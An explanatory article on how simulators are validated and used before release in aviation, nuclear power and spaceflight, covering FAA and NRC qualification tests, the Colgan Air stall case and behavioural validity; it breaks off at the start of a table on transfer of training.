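# Simulators as safety tests before release in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight, and what they offer for machine-learning decision systems

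## What simulators are used for before release

A simulator is a device or program that reproduces how a machine and its surroundings respond, so that people or software can operate it instead of the real machine. A pilot's simulator is usually a copy of the cockpit with a computer-generated view outside the windows, and a reactor operator's is a copy of the control room with the panels connected to a computer instead of a plant. Aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight do much of their safety work on simulators before anyone depends on the real aircraft, reactor or spacecraft. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on machine-learning systems that make or recommend decisions.

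Engineers first check the simulator against the real machine and the way people behave in service, then run the tests and train the operators. The release is the decision that follows, on whether the real machine may go into use. Who makes that decision differs a good deal between the three industries.

### From the Link trainer to the 1980 rule

Edwin Link built the best-known early flight trainer at his family's organ factory between 1927 and 1929, using pneumatic parts from player pianos and organs. He adjusted it by trial and error until it felt right (Page, *Brief History of Flight Simulation*, 2017), and advertised it as both a training aid and an amusement device. Sales picked up once the US Army Air Corps saw the value of practising flight on instruments alone, and American Airlines bought a trainer in 1937. After the Second World War, designers could use analogue computers to solve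 an aircraft's equations of motion instead of imitating its behaviour by feel. Pan American became the first airline to own a full aircraft simulator, for the Boeing 377, and digital simulators followed in the 1960s.

US aviation regulators let simulators replace flying in steps. In 1954 they allowed airlines to run all but four of the manoeuvres in a pilot's proficiency check on a simulator. In 1973, once simulators had visual displays, they cut the training in the aircraft for an airline transport pilot certificate to about an hour and a half. The big step was the final phase of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Advanced Simulation* (1980), which moved everything into the simulator except work on the parked aircraft, a check on a regular route and a first period of airline flying. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *International Standards Summary*, several other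 countries, most notably Britain, followed within a decade. By 2006 the FAA was letting some pilots do all their required training and testing in a simulator, depending on their experience and the simulator's level, from A to D.

### Why these industries rehearse

In April 2026, the Artemis II crew received a warning of a suspected cabin leak fifteen minutes before a crucial engine burn on their flight to the Moon. In *'Cabin leak suspected'*, Dobrijevic (2026) reports the recollections of the pilot, Victor Glover, and writes that the same warning five minutes later could have changed everything. The four astronauts had trained together for three years (NASA, 2026), though we can't tell from one astronaut's recollections how much that training helped. But nobody can schedule an event like this on the real spacecraft, and a crew that first encounters it in flight has minutes to respond correctly.

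Other situations are common enough to practise for real, but too dangerous. The FAA's examples were wind shear (a sudden change in the wind along the flight path) and a tyre bursting on landing. By then, US airlines had had 67 accidents while training in aircraft since 1962, nearly four a year, and six of them were fatal. The older training also missed much of what caused accidents on passenger flights. The FAA interpreted the accident statistics as showing that crews could mostly fly the manoeuvre but failed to deal with the abnormal situation around it, which instructors could not safely create in an aircraft. The agency was arguing for its own rule and had a motive besides safety, since the rule was also expected to save over 73 million gallons of fuel a year, but the safety argument holds up without that saving.

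The need for simulators is even clearer in nuclear power, because no one would damage a reactor core to test how operators respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore asks for control-room training on a simulator that covers normal operation, the disturbances a plant should expect and a range of accidents. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Upgrade and Modernization of Nuclear Power Plant Training Simulators* (2006) repeats the wording of this request.

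An instructor can also reset a simulator to the same second and give the next crew exactly the same failure. On a real machine, the weather, fuel load and wear on the parts will have changed between runs, so if two crews respond differently, it is hard to tell whether the crews or the conditions caused the difference.

### Three uses, three kinds of evidence

Finding design faults can start earliest, because it does not need a finished machine. Engineers run a model of the design under conditions it should survive and look for those in which it fails. NASA tried out its guidance for such models on several working examples, including propellant sloshing in an Orion spacecraft tank and the crew capsule hitting water. Simulators can also reveal faults in procedures. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators* describes how operators try plant procedures on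 the simulator before anyone relies on them in the plant. This use provides evidence of particular defects, which engineers can reproduce and fix. A run that finds no defect is much weaker evidence, because the simulator contains only the failures that somebody thought to program.

Tests of operators and automation together measure how long a task takes, which alarms the crew misses, and whether the crew keeps the machine within its limits. If a manufacturer replaces rows of knobs with a single multifunction display, pilots can no longer find a control by touch in a smoke-filled cockpit, and several urgent functions may share one screen. Aviation Today's *Human Factors in Avionics Certification* (2004) explains that reviewers may then ask for task times on both the old and new panels, in scenarios that combine the worst tasks. The results depend heavily on which pilots are tested. *Role and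 Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* (2025), a guide from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, covers how many pilots to use and what training they should have.

Training produces evidence about people, because an examiner watches a candidate handle a simulated failure and decides whether that person is fit to operate the plant. People also want to know about the transfer of training, meaning the effect of simulator practice on performance in the real machine. The FAA claimed in 1980 that a very high percentage of the learning transferred. When the agency rewrote its simulator standards in 2006, a member of the public replied that it needed statistics to prove that simulator training had reduced accidents. The FAA answered, accurately, that the new rule only set standards for the devices and did not oblige anyone to use them, but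 this did not address whether the training had reduced accidents.

It is easy to misapply evidence from one use of a simulator to another. A crew that has drilled a scenario for months may work around a badly placed alarm without noticing, so their success is poor evidence that the display is well designed. Conversely, a sound design can do badly in a test because the operators have had only an hour with it. The simulators also differ, because one used during design represents drawings of a machine that may still change, whereas a training simulator has to match the machine as built.

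### Kinds of simulator, and ways to run them

The IAEA sorts nuclear simulators into five main types. Other industries use different names, but their simulators cover much the same range, from a desktop program to a copy of the whole workplace.

| Kind | What the operator works with | What the computer models | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic-principles simulator | Desktop screen | The main physical processes of a plant type | Teaching how a plant works |
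| Part-task trainer | Screen or a few real panels | One or a few systems, in detail | Practising tasks on those systems |
| Classroom or portable simulator | Virtual panels on screens | Nearly everything a full-scope simulator models | Practice without the replica room |
| Engineering simulator | Virtual panels on screens | Nearly everything a full-scope simulator models | Technical work outside the other categories |
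| Full-scope simulator | Replica of the main control room, sometimes with the remote shutdown panels | The main systems of one particular plant | Crew training and examinations |

The FAA's *AC 121-14C* (1980) defines an aircraft simulator at the full-scope end, as a device that duplicates the cockpit of a specific aircraft and can closely represent that aircraft on the ground and in flight. The classroom and engineering simulators in the table can contain much the same model as the full replica. The quality of the model is independent of the room around the operator, so a convincing room is not evidence that the equations are accurate.

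How a simulator is run matters as much as what kind it is. In a human-in-the-loop test, people act on the simulated system in real time and their actions change what happens next. Fast-time simulation runs faster than real time without human participants, so engineers can cover many cases, often by choosing the wind, vehicle weight and time of failure at random. A thousand one-hour scenarios would occupy a single crew for 25 working weeks of 40 hours, while a computer might finish them overnight. But fast-time simulation is less realistic, because any operator in it is also a model and can make only the kinds of errors its programmers included.

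A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real equipment to a simulated environment. In a spacecraft test, the simulator sends simulated sensor readings to a real flight computer, receives its commands, calculates how the spacecraft would have moved, and sends back updated readings, many times a second. The method is good at catching timing and wiring faults that a software copy of the flight computer might not have.

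NASA's handbook on models and simulations (NASA, 2026) uses another division that cuts across this one. "Virtual" simulation puts real people in a simulated machine, as in the handbook's example of a flight simulator. "Constructive" simulation puts simulated people in a simulated machine. "Live" simulation has real people use the real machine in a pretend situation. The wet dress rehearsal before a Moon launch, in which ground teams fuel the rocket and practise the countdown, fits the live category well.

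### The words for judging a simulator

Verification is checking whether a system or model meets its specification. For example, if the specification requires the simulated landing gear to take twelve seconds to come down, the tester checks that it does.

Validation checks whether a system or model matches the real world closely enough for a stated use. For example, an engineer might validate a simulator by comparing its stopping distance on a wet runway with recordings from the actual aircraft. A simulator can match its specification but not the aircraft, as when its landing gear takes the specified twelve seconds to move but the real gear takes fifteen.

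A simulator is valid only for a stated use. One that is valid for teaching the order of the steps in an engine start can be useless for predicting how the aircraft handles in a stall. A simulator's domain of validation is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared it with real data and found it adequate. The program still runs outside that range, and its output looks just as precise. The NASA handbook accepts that people will sometimes extrapolate beyond the domain of validation.

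Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real thing, and it comes in three kinds:

- Physical fidelity is likeness in appearance, as when a replica control room has every switch in the position it has in the plant.
- Functional fidelity is likeness in response: the operator closes a valve, and the pressure on the gauge falls at the rate it would in the plant.
- Psychological fidelity is likeness in the demands on people, as when a crew has to pick out the one alarm that matters while forty others sound and a supervisor is on the telephone.

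A device can be strong in one kind of fidelity and weak in the others. *Simulator Training*, from the US Department of Energy (DOE), describes full-scope simulators as high in both physical and functional fidelity. Neither guarantees psychological fidelity, because trainees always know that they are not operating a real reactor.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. An example is a pilot who diverts because the flight computer shows low fuel, without looking at the gauges that contradict it. The bias depends on both the person and the machine, so engineers look for it in human-in-the-loop tests rather than fast-time runs, which involve no people.

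### What release means, and who decides

In aviation, releasing a new design means getting it type-certified. The manufacturer shows that the design meets the airworthiness standards, and the regulator (the FAA in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the EU) issues a type certificate. These standards concern the crew as well as the structure. At the FAA's request, an advisory committee examined how the design and certification of flight decks contribute to crew error. The committee reported in 2004, and in 2013 the FAA turned its recommendations into a rule on flight-deck equipment.

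A nuclear plant needs an operating licence from the national regulator (in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission). Control-room staff must be authorised separately, and the IAEA notes that countries differ in how they examine candidates and in which organisation grants the authorisation. New plants now get their full-scope simulator by the commissioning phase or earlier, so crews can practise while engineers are still testing the plant. The international design standard for control rooms covers how work is divided between operators and automation. A catalogue summary of it, iTeh Standards' *Nuclear power plants*, lists validation and assessment of human performance among the standard's applications, from design through commissioning to later changes.

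Before a launch, NASA managers decide whether to proceed at a flight readiness review, where they ask each team in turn whether it is "go". At the two-day review for Artemis II, the mission management team, the leaders of several NASA centres and the four astronauts went through the risks and the plans for meeting them, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA Administrator teases further Artemis program updates in one-on-one interview* (2026). The review ended on 12 March 2026 with a "go" for an attempt on 1 April, on condition that teams closed their remaining open work, as NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) records. A helium fault had already made the mission miss its March launch dates, and Byrne (2026), in *NASA targets Artemis II crewed moon mission for April 1 launch*, quotes a senior manager promising to be guided by the hardware. Simulation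 results are one part of the material reviewed. NASA's software engineering handbook also lists test summaries and a comparison of how long crew procedures take with how long the crew would have.

Two differences affect how much these decisions must rely on simulator evidence. First, a readiness decision covers one flight, while a type certificate covers every aircraft built to the design over decades, and airlines keep learning about the design as they fly it. Second, the FAA and the nuclear regulators judge machines that belong to others, but NASA polls managers who have spent years getting the same mission to the launch pad. Their poll can still be useful, but their involvement is a reason to have written rules for when to believe a simulation before the meeting starts.

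### Why spaceflight leans hardest on simulation

According to the NASA handbook, commercial aircraft manufacturers can support their models with hours of flight testing, but NASA mostly cannot. NASA's systems are often one of a kind, and there may be no second flight. A failure can kill the crew or destroy irreplaceable equipment, and each test is slow and expensive. Flight tests are therefore "typically limited", and NASA's engineers depend on models more than engineers in most other industries do.

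The same shortage of flights also leaves less real data to check the models against. The handbook allows engineers to compare a model with a similar system or a more detailed model instead, provided that they consider how close the substitute is to the real thing. This works well for some problems. A team modelling a capsule hitting the sea can drop a mock-up into a pool, but no test site on Earth has both the gravity and the thin air needed to check a model of a powered descent to Mars.

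A simulator also includes only the risks its builders know about. Scientific American reported that, before Artemis II launched, NASA's managers stressed that the mission carried unknown risks because it would do something no earlier mission had done. Spaceflight is therefore the industry that relies most on simulation and has the least means of finding out where its simulators are wrong.

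## Checking the simulator against the real machine

Aviation regulators can put a simulator through a manoeuvre that a real aircraft has already flown with recording instruments on board, and compare the two recordings. If the recordings match closely enough, the regulator grants qualification, which is its formal acceptance of the simulator for stated training or testing tasks. NASA mostly lacks such flight recordings. Nuclear regulators can make this comparison for ordinary operation but not for most accidents, and a new reactor design has no recordings at all.

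### How the FAA qualifies a flight simulator

The US rules are in the FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016). The work starts with validation data, normally from flight tests in which the manufacturer records the pilot's control movements and the aircraft's speed, attitude and acceleration. The sponsor (the airline or training company responsible for the simulator) then compiles a qualification test guide. For each test, the guide lists the conditions, such as weight, flap setting and speed. It shows the aircraft's recording beside the simulator's result for the same control inputs, and gives the tolerance, the largest difference the FAA will accept.

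These tests are called objective because anyone can check the result by measuring the gap between two lines. Pilots who know the aircraft also fly subjective tests, in which they work through normal and emergency procedures and check the airport scenery from the approach, the sounds, the bumps of the runway and the instructor's controls. A pilot may notice that the simulator feels heavy in a turn even when every plot is within tolerance. But pilots also adapt quickly to a simulator's quirks, so their approval can't replace the measurements.

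The FAA then assigns the simulator a level from A to D. All four levels need a moving platform, with at least three directions of movement at levels A and B and six at C and D. Levels A and B need an outside view at least 45 degrees wide and 30 degrees high for each pilot, while C and D need 180 by 40 degrees. Level D adds objective tests of sound and vibration. The higher the level, the more training tasks an airline may do in the simulator instead of the aircraft. Flight training devices are a separate category and generally have no motion. In 2016 the FAA added a high-fidelity level, Level 7, to that category.

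A simulator can stop matching the aircraft after it qualifies, because springs wear and engineers change the software. Sponsors therefore repeat all the objective tests each year, spread over at least four sessions, and check the device's basic functions before each day's use. FAA evaluators normally return once a year and rerun some of the tests. The sponsor has to log every discrepancy, and if a component is missing or broken, the simulator can't be used for tasks that need it until someone fixes the problem.

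The repeat tests compare the simulator with the data in the original guide, so they are good at finding drift but can't find an error in that data, or in a part of the machine that nobody chose to test. The simulators for the Boeing 737 MAX went into service with an error in the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand.

### A turn, a roll and a delay

One of the first objective tests is for taxiing. The test crew steers the aircraft round the tightest circle it can, usually without brakes and with just enough thrust to keep it moving, and engineers plot the paths of the wheels. The radius of the simulator's turn must be within 0.9 m or 20% of the aircraft's. Where the FAA gives two tolerances for one quantity, the simulator's sponsor may normally use the looser.

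If an aircraft's turning radius is 20 m, the 20% tolerance is 4 m, so the simulator passes with any radius from 16 to 24 m. For a small aircraft with a radius of 4 m, 20% would be only 0.8 m, so the fixed tolerance of 0.9 m applies instead. An error of 4 m is tolerable for teaching a pilot how early to begin a turn off the runway. It would be far too large for an airport checking whether the same aircraft's wheels would stay on a particular taxiway, and the simulator's certificate does not justify that use.

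Control response has tighter limits. In the roll test, the pilot turns the control wheel through about a third of its travel and engineers measure how fast the aircraft banks. The simulator's roll rate must match the aircraft's to within 2 degrees per second or 10%, whichever is larger. If the aircraft rolls at 15 degrees per second, 10% is 1.5, so the simulator may roll at anything from 13 to 17 degrees per second.

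Even a roll-rate error this small adds up over time. After two seconds, ignoring the time the roll takes to build, the aircraft has banked 30 degrees and a simulator at the upper limit has banked 34. A companion test measures the bank angle and allows an error of 2 degrees or 10%, which at 30 degrees of bank means 3 degrees. This simulator would therefore pass the rate test but fail the angle test. Much of the value of the FAA's long list of tests comes from overlaps like this one, where one test catches errors that another lets through.

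The delay test measures how much time the simulator adds to the aircraft's own delay in responding to the controls. The simulator reproduces the aircraft's delay, but it needs extra time to calculate the response, draw the picture and move the platform. Engineers put in a sudden control signal and time the extra delay. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) limits it to 100 milliseconds for the instruments and the motion, and 120 milliseconds for the view outside.

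If the same aircraft is rolling at 15 degrees per second, a picture that is 120 milliseconds late lags it by 1.8 degrees. A pilot who steers by that picture sees too little response, adds more control than necessary, and then has to remove the excess. If the delay is long enough, the pilot's corrections make the simulator swing from side to side in a way the aircraft never would, and the instructor may blame the pilot. The FAA first proposed stricter limits, then adopted these from the latest international guidance.

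Measurements of the moving platform are less decisive because they have no pass mark. The 2016 rule included a test of how faithfully the platform's movements follow the aircraft's, but after comments from the industry the FAA dropped the minimum tolerances and did not require sponsors to repeat the test at later evaluations. How much motion matters to training is a separate dispute.

### Stalls, and the Colgan Air accident

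On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The aircraft, a twin-turboprop Dash 8, had a stick pusher, which forces the control column forward when a stall develops, but the captain repeatedly pulled back against it.

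The Colgan accident became the main example in an argument about simulators. At the time, evaluators mostly checked whether a simulator stalled at the right speed. They paid little attention to how it handled at angles of attack beyond the stall warning, so a simulator could qualify without a reliable model of the buffeting, dropping wing and weak controls that follow. The FAA reviewed several accidents, including Colgan's and the 2001 crash of an American Airlines Airbus in New York, and concluded that poor simulator fidelity, or simulators that could not support certain training tasks, may have contributed. The FAA's caution is justified, because no one can test whether a better-trained captain would have saved the Colgan flight.

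Congress ordered stall and upset training for airline crews in 2010. The FAA wrote the training rule in 2013 and the matching simulator standards in 2016. Airlines had until 12 March 2019, ten years and one month after the accident, to bring existing simulators up to standard if they wanted to use them for the new exercises. Simulators used only for other tasks could keep their old qualification.

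For a full stall, the FAA now wanted an aerodynamic model that went at least 10 degrees past the angle of attack at which the aircraft stalls, objective tests of performance and handling, and an evaluation by a pilot with expert knowledge of the aircraft's stall. CAE, a simulator manufacturer, objected to the 10-degree requirement because a correct recovery reduces the angle immediately, so a trainee should never get that far. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, supported the requirement because peaks of about 10 degrees past the stall were typical of the events it had investigated. However, it pointed out that the Colgan aircraft had gone 13 degrees past its stall.

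The FAA and the NTSB used the same recording. The wing stalled at an angle of attack of about 14 degrees, the pusher operated at about 17.5, and the angle peaked at about 27. The peak was 13 degrees past the stall, but the FAA counted from the pusher, where the pilot should have recognised the stall, and got about 10. A model that ended 10 degrees past the stall would have stopped at 24 degrees. That would have covered the first overshoot but not the peak, which came only after the pilot had fought the pusher several times over half a minute.

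In the other case the FAA examined, the crash of Pinnacle Airlines flight 3701 in 2004, the pusher first operated at 10.5 degrees. The aircraft stayed inside the range that the FAA wanted modelled, up to 20.5 degrees, for about eleven seconds and three operations of the pusher. The FAA told the NTSB that an instructor should stop the exercise long before a trainee has resisted the pusher that often. CAE's argument is the weaker of the two, because a trainee who always recovers correctly doesn't need the training. But the FAA's case also relies on an unpublished simulator study. Industry guidance had recommended the 10-degree range since 1986, so the agency was mostly making an old recommendation compulsory.

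Good data on deep stalls are scarce. Manufacturers avoid flying large aircraft deep into a stall because the pilots might be unable to recover, and the aircraft's behaviour varies from one stall to the next. An aircraft stalled twice from the same speed may drop its left wing the first time and its right wing the second. A simulator that dropped the left wing both times could match the first recording perfectly and fail to match the second.

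For this reason the FAA accepted "type representative" models beyond the stall. Such a model has to show behaviour characteristic of the aircraft type, but need not match a particular recording within tolerances. Engineers can build one from wind-tunnel results, analysis and whatever flight data exist, and the sponsor has to submit a statement explaining where the model came from. The data need not come from the aircraft's manufacturer. For some older simulators, where recordings of stalls in cruise or in a turn may not exist, the FAA dropped the objective tests for those conditions but still required the model and the expert pilot's evaluation. It also allowed for exceptions if a sponsor could not find a suitable pilot.

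This standard is clearly looser than the one for the taxi turn. It is defensible for training, because a pilot who learns to lower the nose despite a dropping wing has learned the right response, whichever wing drops. But a model that is too gentle would teach pilots that a stall is easier to recover from than it is, and the expert pilot is the only safeguard against that. Accident investigators would be unwise to use such a model to work out what an aircraft did.

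The FAA also set requirements for simulator training in recovery from upsets, which the rule defines as a nose more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, or a bank of more than 45 degrees. Sponsors had to test recovery exercises against the simulator's domain of validation, which is the range of conditions in which evidence shows that it matches the aircraft. They also had to give instructors a display or another means of seeing whether an exercise had left that range. Without that, an instructor could praise a recovery that worked only because data no longer supported the simulator's equations. The FAA estimated that modifying existing simulators for all the new training would cost $72.7 million.

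### International standards and headsets

Many countries base their simulator rules on a manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The manual uses the training task to determine how much fidelity is needed, and rates features such as the flight model, the view and the motion separately. The FAA adopted parts of it in 2016 so that manufacturers would not have to build different devices for different countries, but kept its own levels and field-of-view requirement. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed to go further and describe each device by a "capability signature", a list of its features with a fidelity rating for each, so that a training school could match the list to the task.

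Rating each feature separately makes sense because a single letter doesn't show which features are good and which are weak. A device with an exact cockpit and a mediocre view might be ideal for practising engine fires but poor for landings. Separate ratings also make it easier to accept devices that don't fit the old levels, such as the headset.

EASA qualified the first simulator with a virtual-reality headset in 2021, for the Robinson R22 helicopter. The FAA first qualified one in 2024, for the Airbus H125 helicopter. The same Swiss company, now called Loft Dynamics, made both. Helicopter pilots need to see down past the skids when they hover, and a screen wide and tall enough to show that view is expensive. A headset lets the pilot look in every direction, and the simulator fits in an ordinary room.

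The standard tests do not fully suit headsets, though. A requirement for a view 180 degrees wide assumes a fixed screen, whereas a headset shows a smaller area that moves with the head. The delay test measures the time from a control movement to the change in the picture, but a pilot in a headset also changes the picture by looking round, and a lag there can cause nausea as well as poor flying. The pilot must also find real switches while seeing only computer-drawn images of them. An error of a couple of centimetres between the two, which would not matter in a conventional cockpit, can make the pilot reach for the wrong switch. An evaluator has to add tests for all of these differences. Under the 2016 rule, the FAA can accept an alternative standard if the sponsor shows that it gives an equivalent level of safety, and the alternative then becomes a permanent part of that simulator's qualification.

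### Nuclear simulators and their reference plants

US nuclear rules tie a simulator to one particular plant, its reference plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plant owners to have a simulator for licensing examinations by May 1991. Until then, according to the Federal Register (2001), the industry had pointed to uncertainties in the technology and the small number of simulators that copied a specific plant. Candidates still had to make five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or shrink) at the real plant. Since 2001 they have been able to make these changes on the simulator instead, so some operators receive a licence without having changed the power of a real reactor.

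Section 55.46 of the NRC's regulations sets the conditions (eCFR, *Simulation facilities*, as of July 2026). The simulator must respond as the plant would be expected to, both to operators' actions and to the normal, disturbed and accident conditions it is designed to simulate. If candidates are to use it for their reactivity changes, its model must also match the plant's most recent core load. Operators replace part of the fuel at each refuelling, and fresh fuel responds differently from used fuel, so a simulator that was accurate last year may teach candidates to expect the wrong response from the reactor this year.

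The tolerances are in an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, not in Section 55.46 itself. The NRC states in Regulatory Guide 1.149 which edition of the standard it accepts. The current edition is ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), which the standards body reaffirmed in 2024. The guide's fourth revision endorses the 2009 edition, and the NRC did not propose a fifth revision endorsing the 2018 edition until April 2026, in its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026). Owners may use another method if they can justify it.

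The simplest tests are steady-state tests, in which engineers hold the simulator at a constant power and compare its temperatures, pressures and flows with readings from the plant at the same power. The standard's 1985 edition allowed a difference of 2% for the critical values and 10% for the rest. For a coolant pressure of 155 bar, 2% is 3.1 bar. A simulator that fails these tests has an error in its basic balance of heat and water, so its accident simulations deserve little trust.

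Transient tests follow a change over time, such as a reactor shutdown, the loss of all the pumps feeding water to the steam generators, or a large break in a coolant pipe. When a plant shuts down unexpectedly, engineers can run the same event on the simulator and compare the results with the plant's recordings. The 2009 edition added a section on these post-event tests, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022), an early staff draft of the new guide. These tests probably provide the best evidence of a nuclear simulator's accuracy, because nobody chose the event to suit the simulator. No such recording exists for a large pipe break, so engineers compare the simulator with the predictions of safety-analysis programs.

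In scenario-based testing, instructors run the exact scenario planned for a lesson or an examination and check the simulator's responses along the way. When the NRC was preparing the 2001 rule, a commenter called this an extra burden because instructors already tried out their scenarios to see that they met the training objectives. But a scenario can meet its objectives even if the simulated plant does something the real one would not. The agency and the industry agreed in principle on a method for this testing in December 2007.

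Detailed data often don't exist for the later stages of a severe scenario, after several systems have failed. The NRC expects experts to confirm at least that the key readings move in the expected direction for these stages, and that no alarm or automatic action is missing or appears without cause. This minimum is sensible but low. If the real pressure would fall by 40 bar in ten minutes and the simulated pressure falls by only 10, the simulator would still pass the check on direction. The crew in the simulator would then have far longer to respond than the crew in the plant, so measuring whether operators have enough time requires a stricter test.

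The NRC has also changed who looks at the results. Owners used to certify their simulators, report failed tests, and run a quarter of the tests each year on a four-year cycle. The 2001 rule ended the certification and the fixed cycle. Vick and Goodman's *Implementation of 10 CFR 55.46 "Simulation Facilities"* attributes the change to better technology and more than 14 years of successful experience. Owners must still test throughout the simulator's life, correct the errors they find, keep the results for four years, and show NRC staff any failures still uncorrected at the time of an examination or inspection. The NRC therefore relies more on owners' own testing than the FAA does, since the FAA visits every year.

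### Plants that nobody has run yet

The simulator for a first-of-its-kind nuclear plant cannot be compared with the real plant, because the plant has never run. Its future operators still need the simulator, because they must have licences before anyone loads fuel.

The NRC's definitions allow performance testing to compare the simulator with either actual or predicted plant performance, so testing can begin before the plant runs. But the condition that the simulator match the plant's most recent core load was harder to meet, because a plant that has never held fuel has no such core. In 2022, after licensing operators at reactors under construction, NRC staff drafted wording that would let the simulator copy the intended first core and would define a reference plant as one that "may or may not be actually constructed". The text of section 55.46 in force in July 2026 still lacked the provision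 for a first core. An owner can also ask the NRC to approve a simulator that does not meet the usual definition, by describing it and submitting its test results.

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a set of regulations for advanced reactors that includes a section on plants designed to control accidents without relying on their operators. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* allows these plants' simulators to model the intended first fuel load until the real fuel goes in. The owner may also leave a simulator error uncorrected after explaining why it will not affect what operators learn or show in an examination, an option that section 55.46 does not offer.

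Section 55.46 may also change. The NRC is revising the part of its regulations that contains it, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten changes, including more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, but none mentions simulators.

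Predictions can be wrong even when engineers are permitted to use them, because they come from another computer model, usually a slower and more detailed one that the designers used for the safety case. If the simulator agrees with that model, engineers know that their simplifications have not changed its results much, which is closer to verification than to validation. If both models contain the same mistaken assumption about how the coolant circulates when the pumps stop, they will agree and both be wrong.

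Engineers can reduce this circularity in several ways. They can build a scaled-down loop with electric heaters instead of fuel and check the coolant model against it. They can compare individual simulated components, such as a pump or a valve, with the same component in an older plant. They can also record the simulator's predictions for the start-up tests before anyone runs them, then compare those predictions with the results as the plant's power is raised in stages. The start-up comparison is the strongest check because the engineers can't fit the model to results they don't yet have, but those results arrive after the operators have done most of their training. If the simulator is wrong, the owner has to retrain the crews as well as correct the model.

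Aviation has a milder form of the same problem, because airlines want trained crews on the day a new aircraft type arrives. The FAA can give a simulator an interim qualification based on the manufacturer's preliminary data, and the sponsor must apply for a full one once the final flight-test data are released. By then, test pilots have usually flown the aircraft for months. A new reactor has no equivalent of test pilots, so its first operators have only simulator experience of the plant when they start running it.

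### Matching responses and real operators

In most objective tests, a computer feeds control movements recorded on a real flight into the simulator, or an evaluator copies them by hand, and engineers check that the simulated aircraft responds as the real one did. This is the right way to test the equations, because a pilot who flew slightly differently each time would make the comparison less precise. But the pilot's responses are then an input to the test, recorded from a test pilot who knew what was coming.

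The nuclear rules contain a similar assumption. Before candidates may use a simulator for their reactivity changes, the owner must show that significant control manipulations can be completed without departing from the approved scenario. A run that goes to plan is good evidence about the simulator, but it doesn't show what happens when a crew misreads a gauge and takes the plant into a state the instructor had not prepared for. ANSI also notes that its standard sets no criteria for how training programmes use simulators.

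The Colgan accident shows that a simulator can model an aircraft accurately and still fail to reproduce how a pilot would respond in flight. Suppose a simulator modelled the Dash 8 perfectly at 27 degrees angle of attack, including every roll and buffet. To get there, a pilot has to pull back against the stick pusher repeatedly for half a minute. But a pilot who arrives for a lesson on stalls expects a stall and will probably push the column forward, so an instructor could run the exercise a hundred times without seeing the response that crashed the aircraft.

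## Checking that people behave in the simulator as they would in service

Behavioural validity is the degree to which people act in the simulator as they would in service. A simulator has absolute validity if people respond as quickly and make errors as often in it as they do on the real machine. It has relative validity if it ranks designs or conditions in the right order, even if the response times and error rates are wrong. Suppose pilots take 3 seconds to notice one warning light and 4 seconds to notice another in the simulator, but 5 and 8 seconds in service. The simulator has relative validity because pilots notice the first light sooner in both settings, but an engineer who relied on the 3-second figure would allow them 2 seconds too little.

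A simulator can match its machine on every objective test and still have neither grade. Engineers sometimes adjust a simulator whose equations already match the aircraft because pilots dislike how it feels. *Validation of Aircraft Flight Simulators*, an account of practice in the early 1990s, places these adjustments in the last stage of testing and explains that motion and visual systems can only partly reproduce what a pilot feels and sees.

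### Which grade each use needs

Relative validity is enough for choosing between two displays or finding the worst-placed alarm on a panel. Absolute validity is needed when the result is compared with a fixed limit, such as the 60 seconds a crew has before a tank overflows. Boeing needed absolute validity for its assumption about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond to a failure, and a nuclear acceptance test needs it for every timed action, however well the testers choose their crews. An examination has to rank people correctly and, if it has a pass mark, place them on the correct side of it. Training can do without either kind of validity, as long as what people learn carries over to the real machine.

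Most direct comparisons of simulated and real behaviour come from driving, since researchers can easily put the same person in a simulator and on a road. *Simulator Validity*, a review chapter, concludes that driving simulators generally have relative but not absolute validity for measures such as speed, lane position and the start of braking. But of 44 studies that compared simulated with on-road driving, about half found relative or absolute validity, and a third found neither.

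A simulator can show correctly which conditions are harder without showing which people perform better. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, thirty experienced drivers drove seven scenarios in each of two simulators and took a road test with an expert assessor. The two simulators largely agreed with each other, and harder scenarios had the expected effects, but drivers' performance in the simulators was little related to their performance on the road. Thirty drivers is a small sample, and the different kinds of error on the road were hardly related to each other either, so part of the reason may be that "good driving" isn't a single skill. Still, anyone who wants to use a simulator to decide who is fit to operate a machine should check separately that people who do better in it also do better in service.

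### Measuring what carries over

The usual measure of transfer of training is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

(aircraft hours without simulator practice − aircraft hours with it) ÷ simulator hours

One group of trainees learns a task entirely in the aircraft, while another practises in the simulator first and then trains in the aircraft to the same standard. If the first group needs 10 hours in the aircraft and the second needs 7.5 after 4 hours in the simulator, the ratio of flying hours saved to simulator hours is (10 − 7.5) ÷ 4, or 0.625. Each simulator hour has therefore replaced 37.5 minutes of flying on average.

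The ratio falls as simulator hours grow. Trainees learn the easy things first, such as where the controls are and the order of the steps, and what is left is increasingly what the simulator teaches badly. Trainees also can't save more than the original 10 hours, so after 40 simulator hours the ratio can't be above 0.25, even if they need no flying at all. The table continues the example with invented figures.

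| Simulator hours | Aircraft hours still needed | Ratio | Aircraft hours saved per simulator hour in the latest block |
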